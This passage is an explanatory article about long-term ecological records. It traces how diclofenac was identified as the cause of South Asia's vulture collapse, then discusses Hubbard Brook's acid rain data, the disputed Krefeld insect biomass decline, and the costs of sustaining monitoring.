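In the 1980s the white-rumped vulture (*Gyps bengalensis*) was perhaps the most common large bird of prey in the world. India had more than 400 million livestock, and because Hindu beliefs prohibit the slaughter of cows in much of the country, people left dead cattle in the open or took them to carcass dumps. After skinners removed the hide, a flock of vultures could strip the carcass in a few hours. According to the British Ornithologists' Union, the vulture expert David Houston wrote in 1985 that the bird's ability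 to live alongside people probably made it "the least vulnerable of all vultures".

### Counting birds of prey

Vibhu Prakash, a specialist in birds of prey, studied them at Keoladeo National Park in Rajasthan in the 1980s, for a general research project with American funding. He counted them again in the late 1990s. The Bombay Natural History Society's *Vulture Alert-2* (1999), an email appeal from its director, Asad Rahmani, gives the results. The highest count of white-rumped vultures fell from 2,000 in 1985–86 to 86 in 1998–99. The number of their nests fell from 363 in 1987–88 to 150 in 1996–97 and 20 in 1998–99. The highest count of long-billed vultures fell from 816 to 25. In the 1980s Prakash had seen an average of 80 vultures at a cattle carcass, but in 1998–99, 92 of the 100 carcasses he found had none.

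The decline in one park might have had a local cause, but another general survey provided evidence from the rest of India. The society's staff had counted birds of prey along set road routes between 1991 and 1993, when vultures were so numerous that the surveyors recorded only groups of five or more. They repeated the survey in 2000 and counted every vulture, so the comparison slightly understates the loss. *Catastrophic collapse of Indian white-backed Gyps bengalensis and long-billed Gyps indicus* (2003) reports that numbers fell by more than 92 per cent across more than 6,000 kilometres of comparable routes, as much inside protected areas as outside them.

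Surveyors have repeated the routes several times since. Because they did not drive every route each time, Prakash, Galligan and colleagues (2019), in *Recent changes in populations of Critically Endangered Gyps vultures in India*, fitted a model to the counts:

expected count on route *j* in year *i* = exp(kᵢ + pⱼ)

*p* allows for some routes having more vultures than others, and *k* measures the change between years. If *k* is zero for 1992, the midpoint of the first survey, exp(kᵢ) is the fraction of the 1992 population that remained in year *i*. The table gives this fraction as a percentage. The table combines the Indian and slender-billed vultures because ornithologists counted both as "long-billed" until 2001.

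| Year | White-rumped vulture | Indian and slender-billed vultures |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100% | 100% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 2003 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 2007 | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| 2011 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 2015 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Sanctuary Nature Foundation's *The Vulture Crisis* reports that three experts, all former scientists at the society, accepted that vulture numbers had fallen but denied that the birds were close to extinction. One, S. M. Satheesan, blamed the decline on a shortage of food and nesting places. Rahmani answered that carcasses were rotting uneaten all over the country, which villagers had noticed before the ornithologists did.

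### Why disease seemed likely

The speed of the decline was itself a clue. If a fraction *s* of adults survives each year and *r* young birds join the breeding population for every adult, then

next year's adults = this year's adults × (s + r)

In large birds of prey, about 95 per cent of adults usually survive each year, so a population would shrink by only about 5 per cent a year even if no young birds joined it. Colonies of white-rumped vultures in Pakistan were shrinking by about 50 per cent a year, so no more than about half of the adults could have been surviving. Pain, Bowden and colleagues used this reasoning in *The race to prevent the extinction of South Asian vultures* (2008) to explain why researchers concentrated on what was killing adult birds rather than on failed nests.

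Prakash had considered several causes by 1999. There was plenty of food, and most of the old nesting trees were still standing. Pesticides might explain why eggs failed, but not why adults died. He thought poisoning unlikely because nobody had seen large numbers of vultures die after feeding at a carcass. Sick birds sat in one place for four or five days with their necks hanging limp, then fell to the ground. This looked to him like a viral disease.

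His argument against poisoning works only for fast-acting poisons. In later experiments, vultures died one to six days after eating contaminated meat. In that time, wild birds could have flown far from the carcass and from each other.

For a while the evidence for an infection seemed to get stronger. Reports of the decline came first from northern India and later from Pakistan and Nepal. In Pakistan in 2000, dead birds and birds with drooping necks were most common near the Indian border. Researchers also isolated a herpesvirus and a mycoplasma, a type of bacterium, but nothing connected either with the deaths. Pain and colleagues admit that they favoured disease mainly because they had ruled out everything else they could think of, and that the same reasoning would have supported an unfamiliar pollutant equally well. The westward spread is also consistent with a pollutant, because the painkiller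 diclofenac had been available to vets in India since about 1990 but reached those in Pakistan only in 1998.

### The kidneys

In 1999, post-mortem examinations of two vultures from northern India revealed visceral gout, a coating of uric acid crystals on the internal organs. Birds excrete waste nitrogen as uric acid, which builds up if their kidneys fail. But dehydration, infection and many poisons can cause kidney failure, and pathologists needed fresh carcasses to identify the cause.

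Indian researchers obtained only eight vulture carcasses between February 2000 and June 2001, because permits to collect dead birds took so long to arrive that most carcasses rotted or disappeared first. Permits became even harder to get when the government gave vultures stronger legal protection. India and Nepal also restricted the export of tissue. In *How South Asia's vultures were rescued from the brink of extinction* (Bhushal, 2026), the biologist Munir Virani recalls that Pakistan still had thousands of vultures and allowed his team to send samples to the United States.

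Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues published the decisive study, *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, in 2004. Between 2000 and 2002 they examined 259 dead adult and nearly adult white-rumped vultures, and 219 (85 per cent) had visceral gout. Most had decomposed too far for further tests, so the team did its detailed work on 42 birds, including some juveniles, that had been dead for no more than about a day. Of these, 28 had gout. Nearly all the birds with gout were well fed, and their kidneys showed sudden, severe damage with no sign of long illness, which suggested a poison. But the team found no toxic levels of metals or pesticides, and no virus known to attack birds' kidneys.

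Because the vultures ate mostly dead livestock, the team then asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock drugs were in use. They were looking for one that can damage kidneys and that an animal can absorb by eating it. Only diclofenac met both conditions. The team found it in stored kidneys from all 25 birds with gout and from none of 13 birds without. If the drug had nothing to do with gout, the chance of 25 positive results falling on exactly those 25 birds would be about one in 5.4 billion. A second laboratory retested five of the kidneys and agreed about which contained diclofenac, although its measurement for one was less than a third of the original.

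Even a perfect match does not establish the cause, because kidneys that were already failing might have cleared the drug more slowly, making the residue a result of the illness. To rule this out, Oaks and colleagues gave diclofenac to four captive vultures that were unfit for release. Both birds given the standard livestock dose, and one of the two given a tenth of it, died within 58 hours with the same kidney damage as the wild birds. The team then fed 20 vultures meat from buffalo or goats given the drug.

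| Dose from the meal (milligrams per kilogram of vulture) | Vultures | Deaths from kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (untreated meat) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.005–0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 10 |

The ten birds in the last row ate buffalo meat containing 6.4 micrograms of diclofenac per gram. That is about eight times the level in the muscle of a buffalo the team had treated according to the label, but close to the level in its kidney. The other ten birds ate meat from animals treated according to the label, and three died. Vultures could therefore often survive a single meal from a treated animal, but a wild vulture might eat many such meals in its life.

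Oaks announced the result at a conference in May 2003, months before publication. The Indian researchers quickly tested frozen tissue from the few vultures they had managed to collect in India and Nepal. Again, every bird with gout had diclofenac in its organs, and none of the others did.

### How many carcasses would it take?

Many scientists still doubted that one drug could destroy a population of millions. Cattle clear diclofenac from their bodies in about a week, and a carcass is dangerous mainly if the animal died within a day or two of treatment. It seemed that a huge number of cattle would have to die that soon after treatment to cause the collapse.

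Green, Newton and colleagues (2004), in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines*, tested this objection with a population model in which a vulture risks death every time it feeds. A simplified version shows why the risk adds up. If a fraction *c* of carcasses is lethal, a vulture eats *m* meals a year, and its normal chance of surviving the year is S₀, then its actual chance is

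S = S₀ × (1 − c)ᵐ

Suppose that a vulture feeds every three days, or about 122 times a year, and that one carcass in 200 is lethal. With S₀ at 0.95,

S = 0.95 × 0.995¹²² ≈ 0.52

So nearly half the adults would die each year. The full model also included chicks lost when a parent died, and covered a range of feeding intervals and normal death rates. Between 0.13 and 0.75 per cent of carcasses had to be lethal to produce the declines that surveyors had measured.

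The model also predicted what proportion of dead vultures should have gout. In the simplified version, about 48 of every 100 adults die in a year, and only about 5 of those would have died anyway, so roughly nine in ten of the dead should have gout. Oaks and colleagues had found gout in 85 per cent of the dead vultures they examined. If some other cause had been killing most of the vultures, the proportion would have been much lower.

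To check actual carcasses, researchers collected livers from 1,848 dead livestock at 67 sites in India in 2004 and 2005. About 10 per cent contained diclofenac. In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) combined the concentrations with the results of the feeding experiments. They predicted a fall of 80 to 99 per cent a year, while the road surveys had shown 48 per cent. The difference was within the margin of error, but it suggests that some of the assumptions were too pessimistic. It isn't evidence for another major cause, since the drug was already more than enough to explain the decline.

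### Why no drug assessment had considered vultures

Safety assessments of livestock drugs have mainly considered the treated animal and the people who eat its meat or drink its milk. In India, however, vultures ate the cattle that died during treatment. According to Oaks and colleagues, nobody had linked drug residues with major ecological damage before this case. A general screen for dangerous chemicals would not have helped either. Diclofenac does not accumulate in vultures' bodies, and *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* points out that it breaks down fairly quickly. The paper says the vultures died because they were repeatedly exposed to the drug by a route nobody had recognised.

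Researchers had reported since 1983 that related painkillers could damage the kidneys of chickens and other birds, and people in rural India knew that vultures ate dead cattle. But no one had reported giving diclofenac itself to a bird, so institutions' failure to connect what was already known only partly explains why the danger was missed. Even after the danger was known, regulation still had a gap. As late as 2023, no South Asian country with these vultures required evidence that a new livestock drug was safe for them.

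### The bans and the substitute

Farmers needed a painkiller for their livestock, so a ban was more likely to work if vets had an alternative. Researchers asked zoos and wildlife hospitals which drugs they gave to sick scavenging birds. Meloxicam stood out because vets had used it on 39 *Gyps* vultures and at least 700 other birds without reported harm.

Swan, Naidoo and colleagues (2006), in *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures*, tested meloxicam on African white-backed vultures, which were not then considered threatened. They first confirmed that diclofenac killed this species too, then raised the dose of meloxicam in stages to 2 milligrams per kilogram, above the 1.5 they thought a wild bird could get from a meal. All 40 birds given the top dose survived. That result can rule out a death rate above about 7 per cent but not a much smaller one, so the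 zoo records were also important. After these tests, the team gave meloxicam to a few of the threatened Asian vultures, which also survived.

In May 2006, three years after Oaks's announcement, India ordered an end to the manufacture of diclofenac for livestock. Nepal and Pakistan followed within months. Shops in India could still sell existing stocks, and some farmers gave their livestock the version made for people. Other manufacturers promoted painkillers that also kill vultures. India and Nepal have since banned three of them (aceclofenac, ketoprofen and nimesulide).

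The decline of the white-rumped vulture stopped soon after the 2006 ban, which is further evidence that diclofenac was responsible. The evidence is weaker for the other two species, because their combined numbers had already levelled off between 2003 and 2007. None of the three species has clearly recovered in India. In the 2022 road survey, observers counted 106 white-rumped, 299 Indian and 11 slender-billed vultures on the routes used to measure trends. Down To Earth's *Vultures disappear from 72% of historical nesting sites, WII assessment reveals* describes a search of 425 former nesting sites between 2023 and 2025. Vultures still nested at 120 of them, and surveyors found 93 new sites. Slender-billed vultures had abandoned all 47 of their old sites.

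In Nepal, where meloxicam has largely replaced diclofenac, surveys found that white-rumped vultures increased by 12.7 per cent a year from 2012 to 2025. The BOU considers this about the fastest growth possible for a bird that raises at most one chick a year.

### The estimate of human deaths

Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimate that the loss of the vultures raised human mortality by more than 4 per cent, because dead livestock no longer disappeared quickly. The two economists used maps of vulture habitat to separate districts where vultures had probably been common from districts where they had not, and compared how death rates changed in each:

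effect = change in vulture districts − change in other districts

The subtraction removes anything that affected all districts equally, such as a national vaccination campaign. The Week's *How loss of India's vultures* gives the increase as 4.2 per cent in the districts most suitable for vultures, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year from 2000 to 2005. The widely repeated total of half a million comes from this estimate.

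These figures imply about 2.5 million deaths a year in those districts without the effect, so each percentage point represents about 25,000 deaths, and a modest error in the percentage would change the total a great deal. The method also assumes that death rates in the two groups of districts would otherwise have changed in parallel. Places with many vultures probably also had more livestock and different farming, and India's economy was changing fast in the 1990s, so the groups could have diverged for other reasons. Nobody had counted vultures district by district, and a habitat map shows where they could live, not how many disappeared.

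How people died is also uncertain. Virani attributes the deaths to rabies from the growing number of feral dogs, whereas Frank and Sudarshan blame worse sanitation more generally. The Week adds that the government made tanneries dispose of carcasses with chemicals, which leached into water that people used. Losing the vultures plausibly caused many deaths, but the figure of half a million is an estimate from one statistical comparison.

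### Which records were missing

The counts at Keoladeo and along the roads were by-products of general research on birds of prey. They are fairly good evidence for surveillance monitoring, because nobody would have designed a study to protect a bird that experts considered safe and surveyors found too common to count. But newspapers in northern India gave an earlier warning, reporting by the mid-1990s that vultures had vanished from carcass dumps. The society issued its first alert in November 1998. The counts added proof that the loss was nationwide and too fast for failed breeding to explain.

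More frequent counts would probably have provided that proof sooner. The decline seems to have begun in the early to mid-1990s, but nobody repeated the national survey between 1993 and 2000. After 2000, white-rumped vultures declined by an average of 44 per cent a year. If the earlier decline was similarly fast, even a rough count in 1996 would have revealed it.

Counts could not have identified diclofenac, however, and vultures kept dying while researchers looked for the cause. Between the surveys of 2000 and 2003, the white-rumped population fell by a further 88 per cent. A standing permit to collect dead vultures would have helped most, since the first two birds examined in 1999 already had gout. Drug sales records could have shown that diclofenac reached India several years before Pakistan, which matched the order in which the deaths began. More than 50 companies made the drug for livestock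 in India, but even without their figures, a few dozen interviews were enough to identify it as a possible cause once someone thought of asking vets.

The researchers had also been storing some of the evidence without knowing it. One of the kidneys that tested positive for diclofenac came from a vulture that died in 2000, about three years before the test. That vulture was the only one with gout in which the pathologists had found an infection.

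## Baselines: long-term research sites and the Krefeld insect records

People in India noticed the loss of vultures because the birds declined by almost half each year. A slower loss can be just as large in the end and still escape notice. If the fish in a bay decline by 2 per cent a year, a fisheries scientist will see the stock halve over a 35-year career (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), but each year's decline will be much smaller than the usual difference between good and bad years. A colleague who starts work then will take the halved stock as normal. After three successive careers, about 88 per cent of the fish will have gone, yet no scientist will have seen the stock fall by more than about half.

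A *baseline* is a record of conditions before a change, used to measure that change. Memory is a poor substitute because each generation judges change against the conditions it first knew. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem the *shifting baseline syndrome* in 1995.

### The invisible present

John Magnuson, who studied lakes at the University of Wisconsin, had described a related problem five years earlier. In *Long-term ecological research and the invisible present* (Magnuson 1990), he used "the invisible present" for processes that people overlook because they happen slowly or because their effects appear years after their causes. His example was the number of days each winter that ice covered Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin. One winter's figure means very little. Ten winters show that the ice cover of 1982–83 was unusually brief, and fifty show that brief ice often coincides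 with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The ice season has also been getting shorter, but this shows only in the full record of more than 130 winters.

Short studies can also miss delayed effects. If acid takes twenty years to wash most of the calcium out of a soil, researchers who study only the first three years will find healthy trees and may conclude that the acid is harmless. Magnuson warned that without long-term research, people trying to manage the environment can make serious misjudgements.

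### A research network with a fixed core

In 1980 the US National Science Foundation set up the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network. It started with six sites and now has more than two dozen, including deserts, lakes, coral reefs and Arctic tundra. Researchers at every site study the same five subjects: plant growth, populations of selected species, the build-up and decay of organic matter, the movement of nutrients, and disturbances such as fires and storms. They continue these core measurements for decades and run experiments alongside them.

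Long records help researchers interpret experiments, and experiments help them explain changes in the records. Suppose ecologists water a plot of grassland in the wettest year for a century and the plants grow no better. The rainfall record would show them that the year was unusual, and that their result is only weak evidence that water doesn't limit growth there. Experiments help to explain changes in the records because researchers can alter one thing in one place and leave a similar place alone.

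Scientists are reluctant to change the core measurements even when better methods appear. In *Putting the 'Adaptive' in Adaptive Monitoring*, Pollock, Braga and colleagues suggest keeping routine sampling fixed and adding short bursts of extra sampling when an instrument detects something unusual. Their examples are hypothetical, but the plan resembles what some research sites have done by hand for years.

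### Acid rain at Hubbard Brook

The Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest, in the White Mountains of New Hampshire, is older than the network it later joined. In 1963 the ecologists Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann and their colleagues began to study how a forest gains and loses nutrients. They chose small valleys where little water escapes through the rock below, so that most of the dissolved material leaving a valley passes through a single stream. At the bottom of each valley the stream runs through a V-shaped notch, and the height of the water in the notch shows how fast it is flowing. For each element dissolved in the water, the team could then calculate

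net gain = (concentration in rain × volume of rain) − (concentration in stream × volume of stream water)

A negative result means the valley is losing more of an element than rain brings in, and the difference has to come from rock, soil or plants. In the winter of 1965–66 the team cut down every tree in one valley, then used herbicide to stop regrowth. Nitrate in its stream rose more than fortyfold compared with an uncut valley, which showed how strongly living trees hold on to nitrogen.

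The team measured rain only because it was one side of the budget. The first sample, from the summer of 1963, had a pH of 3.7. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6 from carbon dioxide alone, and each one-point drop in pH means ten times as much acid, so the sample was about 80 times as acidic as clean rain (10^(5.6 − 3.7) ≈ 79).

Researchers detected the acid without a long record, but they took nine years to report acid rain as a regional problem. The acid in one New Hampshire rain sample could have had a local or natural source, and nobody had older measurements from the area for comparison. Some of the missing evidence came from Sweden, where agricultural scientists had been collecting rain since the 1940s to measure the plant nutrients it supplied. In the late 1960s the soil scientist Svante Odén used such records to argue that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian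 lakes. Likens met Odén in 1969, then found acid rain in New York State as well, and published the American findings with Bormann and Noye Johnson in 1972.

The Americans who made decisions about power stations and chimneys did not anticipate acid rain, although the British chemist Robert Angus Smith had described it around industrial cities a century earlier.

Hubbard Brook's long record helped persuade scientists and politicians that further cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions would reduce acid rain. Power companies and some scientists had doubted that acid rain would fall in proportion to emissions, because the supply of other chemicals in the air might limit the reactions that turn the gas into sulphate. If so, an expensive cut could achieve very little. But sulphate in Hubbard Brook's rain and stream water had been falling since about 1970 as American emissions fell. In 1990 Congress amended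 the Clean Air Act to require further cuts, and by 2005 annual sulphur dioxide emissions were more than seven million tons below their 1980 level.

The rain became less acidic faster than the forest recovered. In 1996 Likens and colleagues used the budget to show that decades of acid had washed large amounts of calcium out of the soil, which suggested a cause for the slow recovery. Three years later researchers tested this by spreading a calcium mineral over one valley by helicopter to replace the lost calcium. The sugar maples there became healthier than those in an untreated area.

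This discovery was a by-product of a record kept for a clear scientific purpose. Likens and Bormann chose to measure a few things that any account of a forest's chemistry would need, and one of them turned out to matter for another reason. Detection took almost none of the 27 years between the first sample and the 1990 law.

### The Krefeld society and its traps

The best-known insect record comes from the Entomological Society Krefeld, a group of mostly amateur insect specialists founded in western Germany in 1905. From 1989 its members trapped flying insects in nature reserves using a standard method. They wanted to include insect quantities in assessments of the reserves and to build an archive of specimens for later study. They had not planned to test for a general decline.

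They used Malaise traps, which look like open-sided tents. An insect flies into a wall of netting, climbs towards the light at the top, and falls into a bottle of alcohol. Every trap had the same size, colours, type of netting and orientation. Members emptied the bottles about every 11 days from spring to autumn.

The society weighed its insects wet because dried ones are difficult to identify. Wet insects carry a varying amount of alcohol, so members poured each catch on to a tilted steel sieve and waited until ten seconds passed between two drips before weighing it. When they weighed four samples repeatedly, 84 times in all, the results differed from their average by only 0.4 per cent. The society kept the insects after weighing them, so the archive works rather like a specimen bank.

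Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, analysed the catches from 1989 to 2016. There were 1,503 samples from 63 protected places, with a total weight of 53.54 kilograms. Because some bottles had stayed in place much longer than others, the team's model treated each catch as the sum of unseen daily catches. It allowed for season, habitat and differences between places, and estimated a yearly change of −0.063 on a logarithmic scale:

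biomass after *k* years = biomass at the start × e^(−0.063*k*)

Midsummer insect biomass fell by 6.1 per cent a year, which adds up to a loss of about 82 per cent over 27 years (e^(−1.70) ≈ 0.18). Losses were smaller in spring and autumn, and the estimated loss for the whole season was 76.7 per cent, plus or minus about two percentage points. That margin covers random variation but not the possibility that the society trapped in unrepresentative places, so it can make the estimate look more certain than it is.

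### Four objections to the decline

The society trapped insects at 37 of the 63 places in only one year each, so much of the decline might reflect differences between places instead of changes over time. Hallmann and colleagues explained that repeated trapping could itself reduce the insects in a small reserve. They reran the analysis with only the 26 places trapped in at least two years and found a decline of 76.2 per cent, almost the same as for all 63.

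That reply is fairly convincing for the overall loss but not for its timing. Members returned to an earlier site for another season 33 times, 29 of them in 2013 or later and none between 2004 and 2012. Most repeated sites therefore provide only an early figure and a late one.

A critic could also suspect that the society moved over the years from rich sites to poor ones. Grassland and wasteland traps caught 43 per cent more insects than those on heaths and dunes, so such a shift would create a false decline. But when Hallmann's team analysed the habitats separately, biomass fell in both, by 5.2 per cent a year in the richer group and 7.5 per cent in the poorer one. The sites were not chosen at random, and no statistical correction can fully make up for that. All but six were in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and Hallmann's team claimed only that the result represented lowland reserves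 in western Germany, though newspapers often applied it much more widely.

Weight is a crude measure of insect life because a few large beetles can weigh as much as hundreds of midges. *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa in Malaise Trap Samples?* points out that flies tend to dominate these catches. A large fall in total weight might therefore mean mainly that there were fewer flies. Hallmann's team chose biomass because it indicates how much food insects provide for other animals, and few people had measured it for so long. Later work on hoverflies from the same archive found that species had disappeared as biomass fell, though other ecologists replied that hoverflies are an incomplete guide to other insects. Researchers could test this objection because the society had kept the specimens.

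The fourth difficulty is that the record starts in 1989, with no earlier data to show whether insects were unusually plentiful around that time. If they were, a return to normal would look like a collapse. Hallmann's trend line uses every year, so one exceptional summer can't produce the decline, but several good years at the beginning could exaggerate it.

Longer British records show that the choice of starting year matters. *Moth biomass increases and decreases over 50 years in Britain* (Macgregor et al., 2019) found that moth biomass rose from 1967 to 1982 and then gradually declined. A record starting in 1982 would show only the decline, but average biomass in 2008–2017 was still more than twice that in 1967–1976. In another British study, which used suction traps 12 metres high, insect biomass fell at only one of four sites between 1973 and 2002. Hallmann's team replied that high suction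 traps catch a narrower range of insects, mostly one family of flies. That may explain why the results differ from Krefeld's, but it does not show what a Malaise trap near Krefeld would have caught in 1970.

*Interpreting insect declines* (Didham, Basset and colleagues, 2020) warned that weak studies making extreme claims could damage trust in the many well-documented declines. It listed seven challenges, including establishing a historical baseline and choosing representative sites. The Krefeld data have problems with both, but sites sampled more than once showed a matching decline, so the decline is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

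### Could the weather explain it?

Hallmann's team looked for a cause of the decline but did not find one. Average temperature rose by 0.5 °C, which should have increased the catches, and farmland close to the traps shrank slightly. With these changes included but the unexplained yearly trend left out, the team's model predicted that insects would have increased by about 8 per cent. The team suspected more intensive farming, since fields surrounded 94 per cent of the sites, but had no data on pesticides or fertiliser.

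In spring 2022 the ecologist Jörg Müller was struck by how many insects there were in Bavarian woods and meadows. According to the University of Würzburg's *Important Additional Driver of Insect Decline Identified* (2023), his team then measured an average insect biomass almost as high as the largest values in the Krefeld data. Müller, Hothorn and colleagues reanalysed the Krefeld samples in *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (2023), using more detailed weather records. These covered the weather while each trap was open and unusual weather when the insects were eggs, larvae or pupae.

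Fewer insects survive warm, dry winters, fewer hatch in cold, wet springs, and flying insects struggle to feed and breed in cool, wet summers. Müller's team found that such conditions had been common from 2005 onwards, but that the weather was good in 2022 and the summer before. Once the model included the weather, the calendar year had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.12).

That last result is weaker than it sounds. If the weather and farming both changed steadily over the same decades, a model that includes only the weather will count some of the effect of farming as an effect of weather. Müller also described a dramatic collapse in the Krefeld data in 2005, but the society trapped at four sites that year, all of them new, and poorer sites could produce a similar drop.

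Predicting new data is a better test. Müller, Hothorn and colleagues (2024) stress in a German summary, *Witterung und Witterungsanomalien erklären den Rückgang und Anstieg der Insektenbiomasse in Deutschland*, that the model successfully predicted independent catches from 2016 to 2022, including the increases. The dispute is therefore largely about where those catches came from.

Members of the original team and others published a reply in *Nature* in March 2025, *Weather anomalies cannot explain insect decline*. One of their objections, described in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline*, is that some of the new samples came from artificially created openings in forests. Insects are naturally more numerous there than in other habitats, so a large catch is not evidence of recovery in the reserves. They also criticise the models. According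 to Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature*, new data show no reversal of the trend.

*No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade* (Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence against a recovery. The researchers used the Krefeld society's traps and nearly the same weighing method in 21 reserves across Germany in 2020 and 2021, and found that biomass was about as low as it had been between 2007 and 2016. They note that Müller's team had used somewhat different traps and that different types of Malaise trap catch different amounts, which a comparison co-authored by Müller established.

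They also argue that the test of Müller's model relied heavily on weather variation within a single year. Insects fly more on warm days, so a trap catches more of them even when the population hasn't changed. A model can predict those short-term changes in catch well without explaining a loss over decades.

However, a survey that ended in 2021 can't rule out a good year in 2022. Insects may have recovered briefly in some places while the long decline continued. Hans de Kroon, who led the reply, accepts that climate change affects insects but says the weather paper diverts attention from habitat loss, pesticides and fertiliser. Müller (2026) still treats weather as a main cause in a conference talk, *Complex unsuitable weather conditions as a key stressor*. The two sides partly agree, though, since Müller's team also recommends more high-quality habitat to keep insect populations large enough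 to survive bad years.

In *Insect Decline*, Grevé, Marx and colleagues (2024), all employees of the pesticide maker Bayer, compared the Krefeld decline with 92 possible causes. They pointed to urban growth and more intensive management of grassland, crops and dairy herds, and found no obvious link to weather or pesticides. Their conflict of interest is one reason for caution, and the data are another. Most were averages for the whole of North Rhine-Westphalia, which reveal little about the fields beside a particular trap. The pesticide figures began only in 1996, and the use of treated seed had to be estimated. Almost anything that rose or fell steadily after 1989 will also correlate with a steady decline in insects.

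Researchers have used the same Krefeld catches to blame the insects' decline on farming, weather and land management. The people who set the traps weighed the insects, but in 1989 they had no reason to record which chemicals a neighbouring farmer sprayed. Vulture researchers had a similar gap in their records, but they could examine dead birds to look for a cause. The nearest equivalent for Krefeld is the society's stored insects.

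### Insects elsewhere

The biologist Keith Sockman has since found a steep decline in flying insects far from any farm. He counted them in a Colorado mountain meadow in 15 summers between 2004 and 2024, and reported an average fall of 6.6 per cent a year. OPB's *Insect populations drop even without direct human interference, a new study finds* (2025) reports that a nearby weather station supplied about forty years of data, and that warm summers tended to precede low insect numbers a year later. Sockman concluded that little other than climate change could be responsible. The time lag is evidence for that view, but he reached it partly by ruling out other causes, which is also how vulture experts came to favour a virus. The study also covers only one site.

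*Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (van Klink et al., 2020) combined 166 long-term surveys from around the world. Land insects declined by about 9 per cent a decade, while freshwater insects increased by about 11 per cent, possibly because rivers had become cleaner. At 9 per cent a decade, land insects would decline by about 22 per cent in 27 years (1 − 0.91^2.7), far less than in the Krefeld reserves. An earlier review, *Worldwide decline of the entomofauna* (Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys, 2019), reached much more alarming conclusions, but its literature search included the word "decline", so it was likely to miss studies that found none.

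A continuous record can help separate a long-term trend from recovery after a disturbance, which is very hard to do with samples from only two periods. In 2018 Lister and Garcia reported a collapse of insects in Puerto Rico's Luquillo rainforest, based largely on comparing catches from 1976–77 with their own from 2011–13. Scientists who had worked for decades at Luquillo, an LTER site, replied that their regular surveys showed no such collapse. Hurricanes had hit the forest between the two sampling periods, and insect numbers rise and fall for years as the trees grow back.

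### Amateur and professional records

Germany now has professional insect monitoring that avoids many of the Krefeld record's weaknesses. *Upscaling biodiversity monitoring* describes a national programme in which traps at fixed sites are emptied every two weeks from April to October. Many of the sites belong to the German branch of the LTER network. The programme's researchers also sequence DNA from the catches, and they estimated that one set of samples contained 31,846 insect species.

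| Record | Years | Sites | Samples | Repeat sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krefeld society | 1989–2016 | 63 | 1,503 | 26 sites in more than one year |
| Mühlethaler and colleagues | 2020–21 | 21 | 1,621 | All sites in both years |
| National programme, DNA study | 2019–20 | 31 | 1,815 | Fixed sites, emptied every two weeks |

In two years, each professional project collected more samples than the amateurs had in 27, but neither can show what happened in the 1990s. Two years are also too few to show a trend, since biomass rose by 51 per cent at one of Mühlethaler's sites between 2020 and 2021 and fell by 42 per cent at another. With swings that large, a decline of 6 per cent a year takes a long time to detect.

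The society's members consistently used one type of trap and one weighing method, both of which professional ecologists later adopted. Their choice of sites was less consistent, partly because the society had no permanent monitoring budget. Hallmann and colleagues list many separate projects, in different places and years, with grants from different authorities. The society contributed no samples in 1996, 1998 or 2002.

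Professional projects have trouble with continuity too. During Mühlethaler's survey, some farmers withdrew permission for traps on their land. Others planted flower strips near the traps after the first year, possibly in response to the project, and at two sites this moved the largest catches from the reserve to the field. Grevé and colleagues say that academic projects are usually short, and that most of Europe's new insect monitoring schemes began too recently to provide evidence about past declines.

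Nobody has published what the Krefeld record cost. Volunteers did much of the work, which made it cheap for the public, but a government can't make a volunteer society last a century. Müller has called for a permanent national system to measure insect biomass, which his critics would probably support.

### Paying for long records

The costs are easier to find for acid rain. In the mid-2000s, the two main American networks that measured pollutants in rain and air cost about $10 million a year. A 2005 study put the annual cost of complying with the 1990 acid rain law at about $3 billion and the law's benefits at $122 billion by 2010. Even including the surveys of lakes and streams, monitoring cost less than 0.4 per cent as much as compliance. But these networks were tracking a known problem, so the comparison does not show how much it is worth spending on a record that may never reveal anything.

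Such programmes have lost funding even though they are cheap. The US survey of acid-sensitive lakes and streams had a budget of $2 million a year in the early 1990s and less than half that by 2007. In *Contemplating the future*, Lindenmayer, Burns and colleagues describe Australia's long-term monitoring as too patchy to show whether billions of dollars of environmental spending have worked. In 2014 the government curtailed a national environmental accounting scheme that might have helped. In 2017 the funder of Australia's long-term ecological research network decided to end its support.

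In its 2026 budget request, the US administration proposed cutting funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for the LTER network, by more than half. It also proposed ending nearly all research by the Forest Service, which measures the weather and stream flow at Hubbard Brook, and closing the government programme that runs the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which has counted birds along fixed routes since 1966. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026, but funding for the sites is decided each year, and any gap in their measurements would be permanent.

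## How long it takes to detect a trend

Statisticians can estimate how many years a monitoring record must run before it can show a change. The estimate depends on the speed of the change, the size of the ordinary variation, and how certain people want to be. It is often between ten and thirty years, which is longer than most research grants last and sometimes longer than it is safe to wait.

### Noise, false alarms and power

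Suppose a station measures a pollutant every month. *Noise* is the variation that remains after an analyst removes any long-term trend and the seasonal cycle. If the noise is 10 per cent, about two-thirds of the readings lie within 10 per cent of the value expected for their month.

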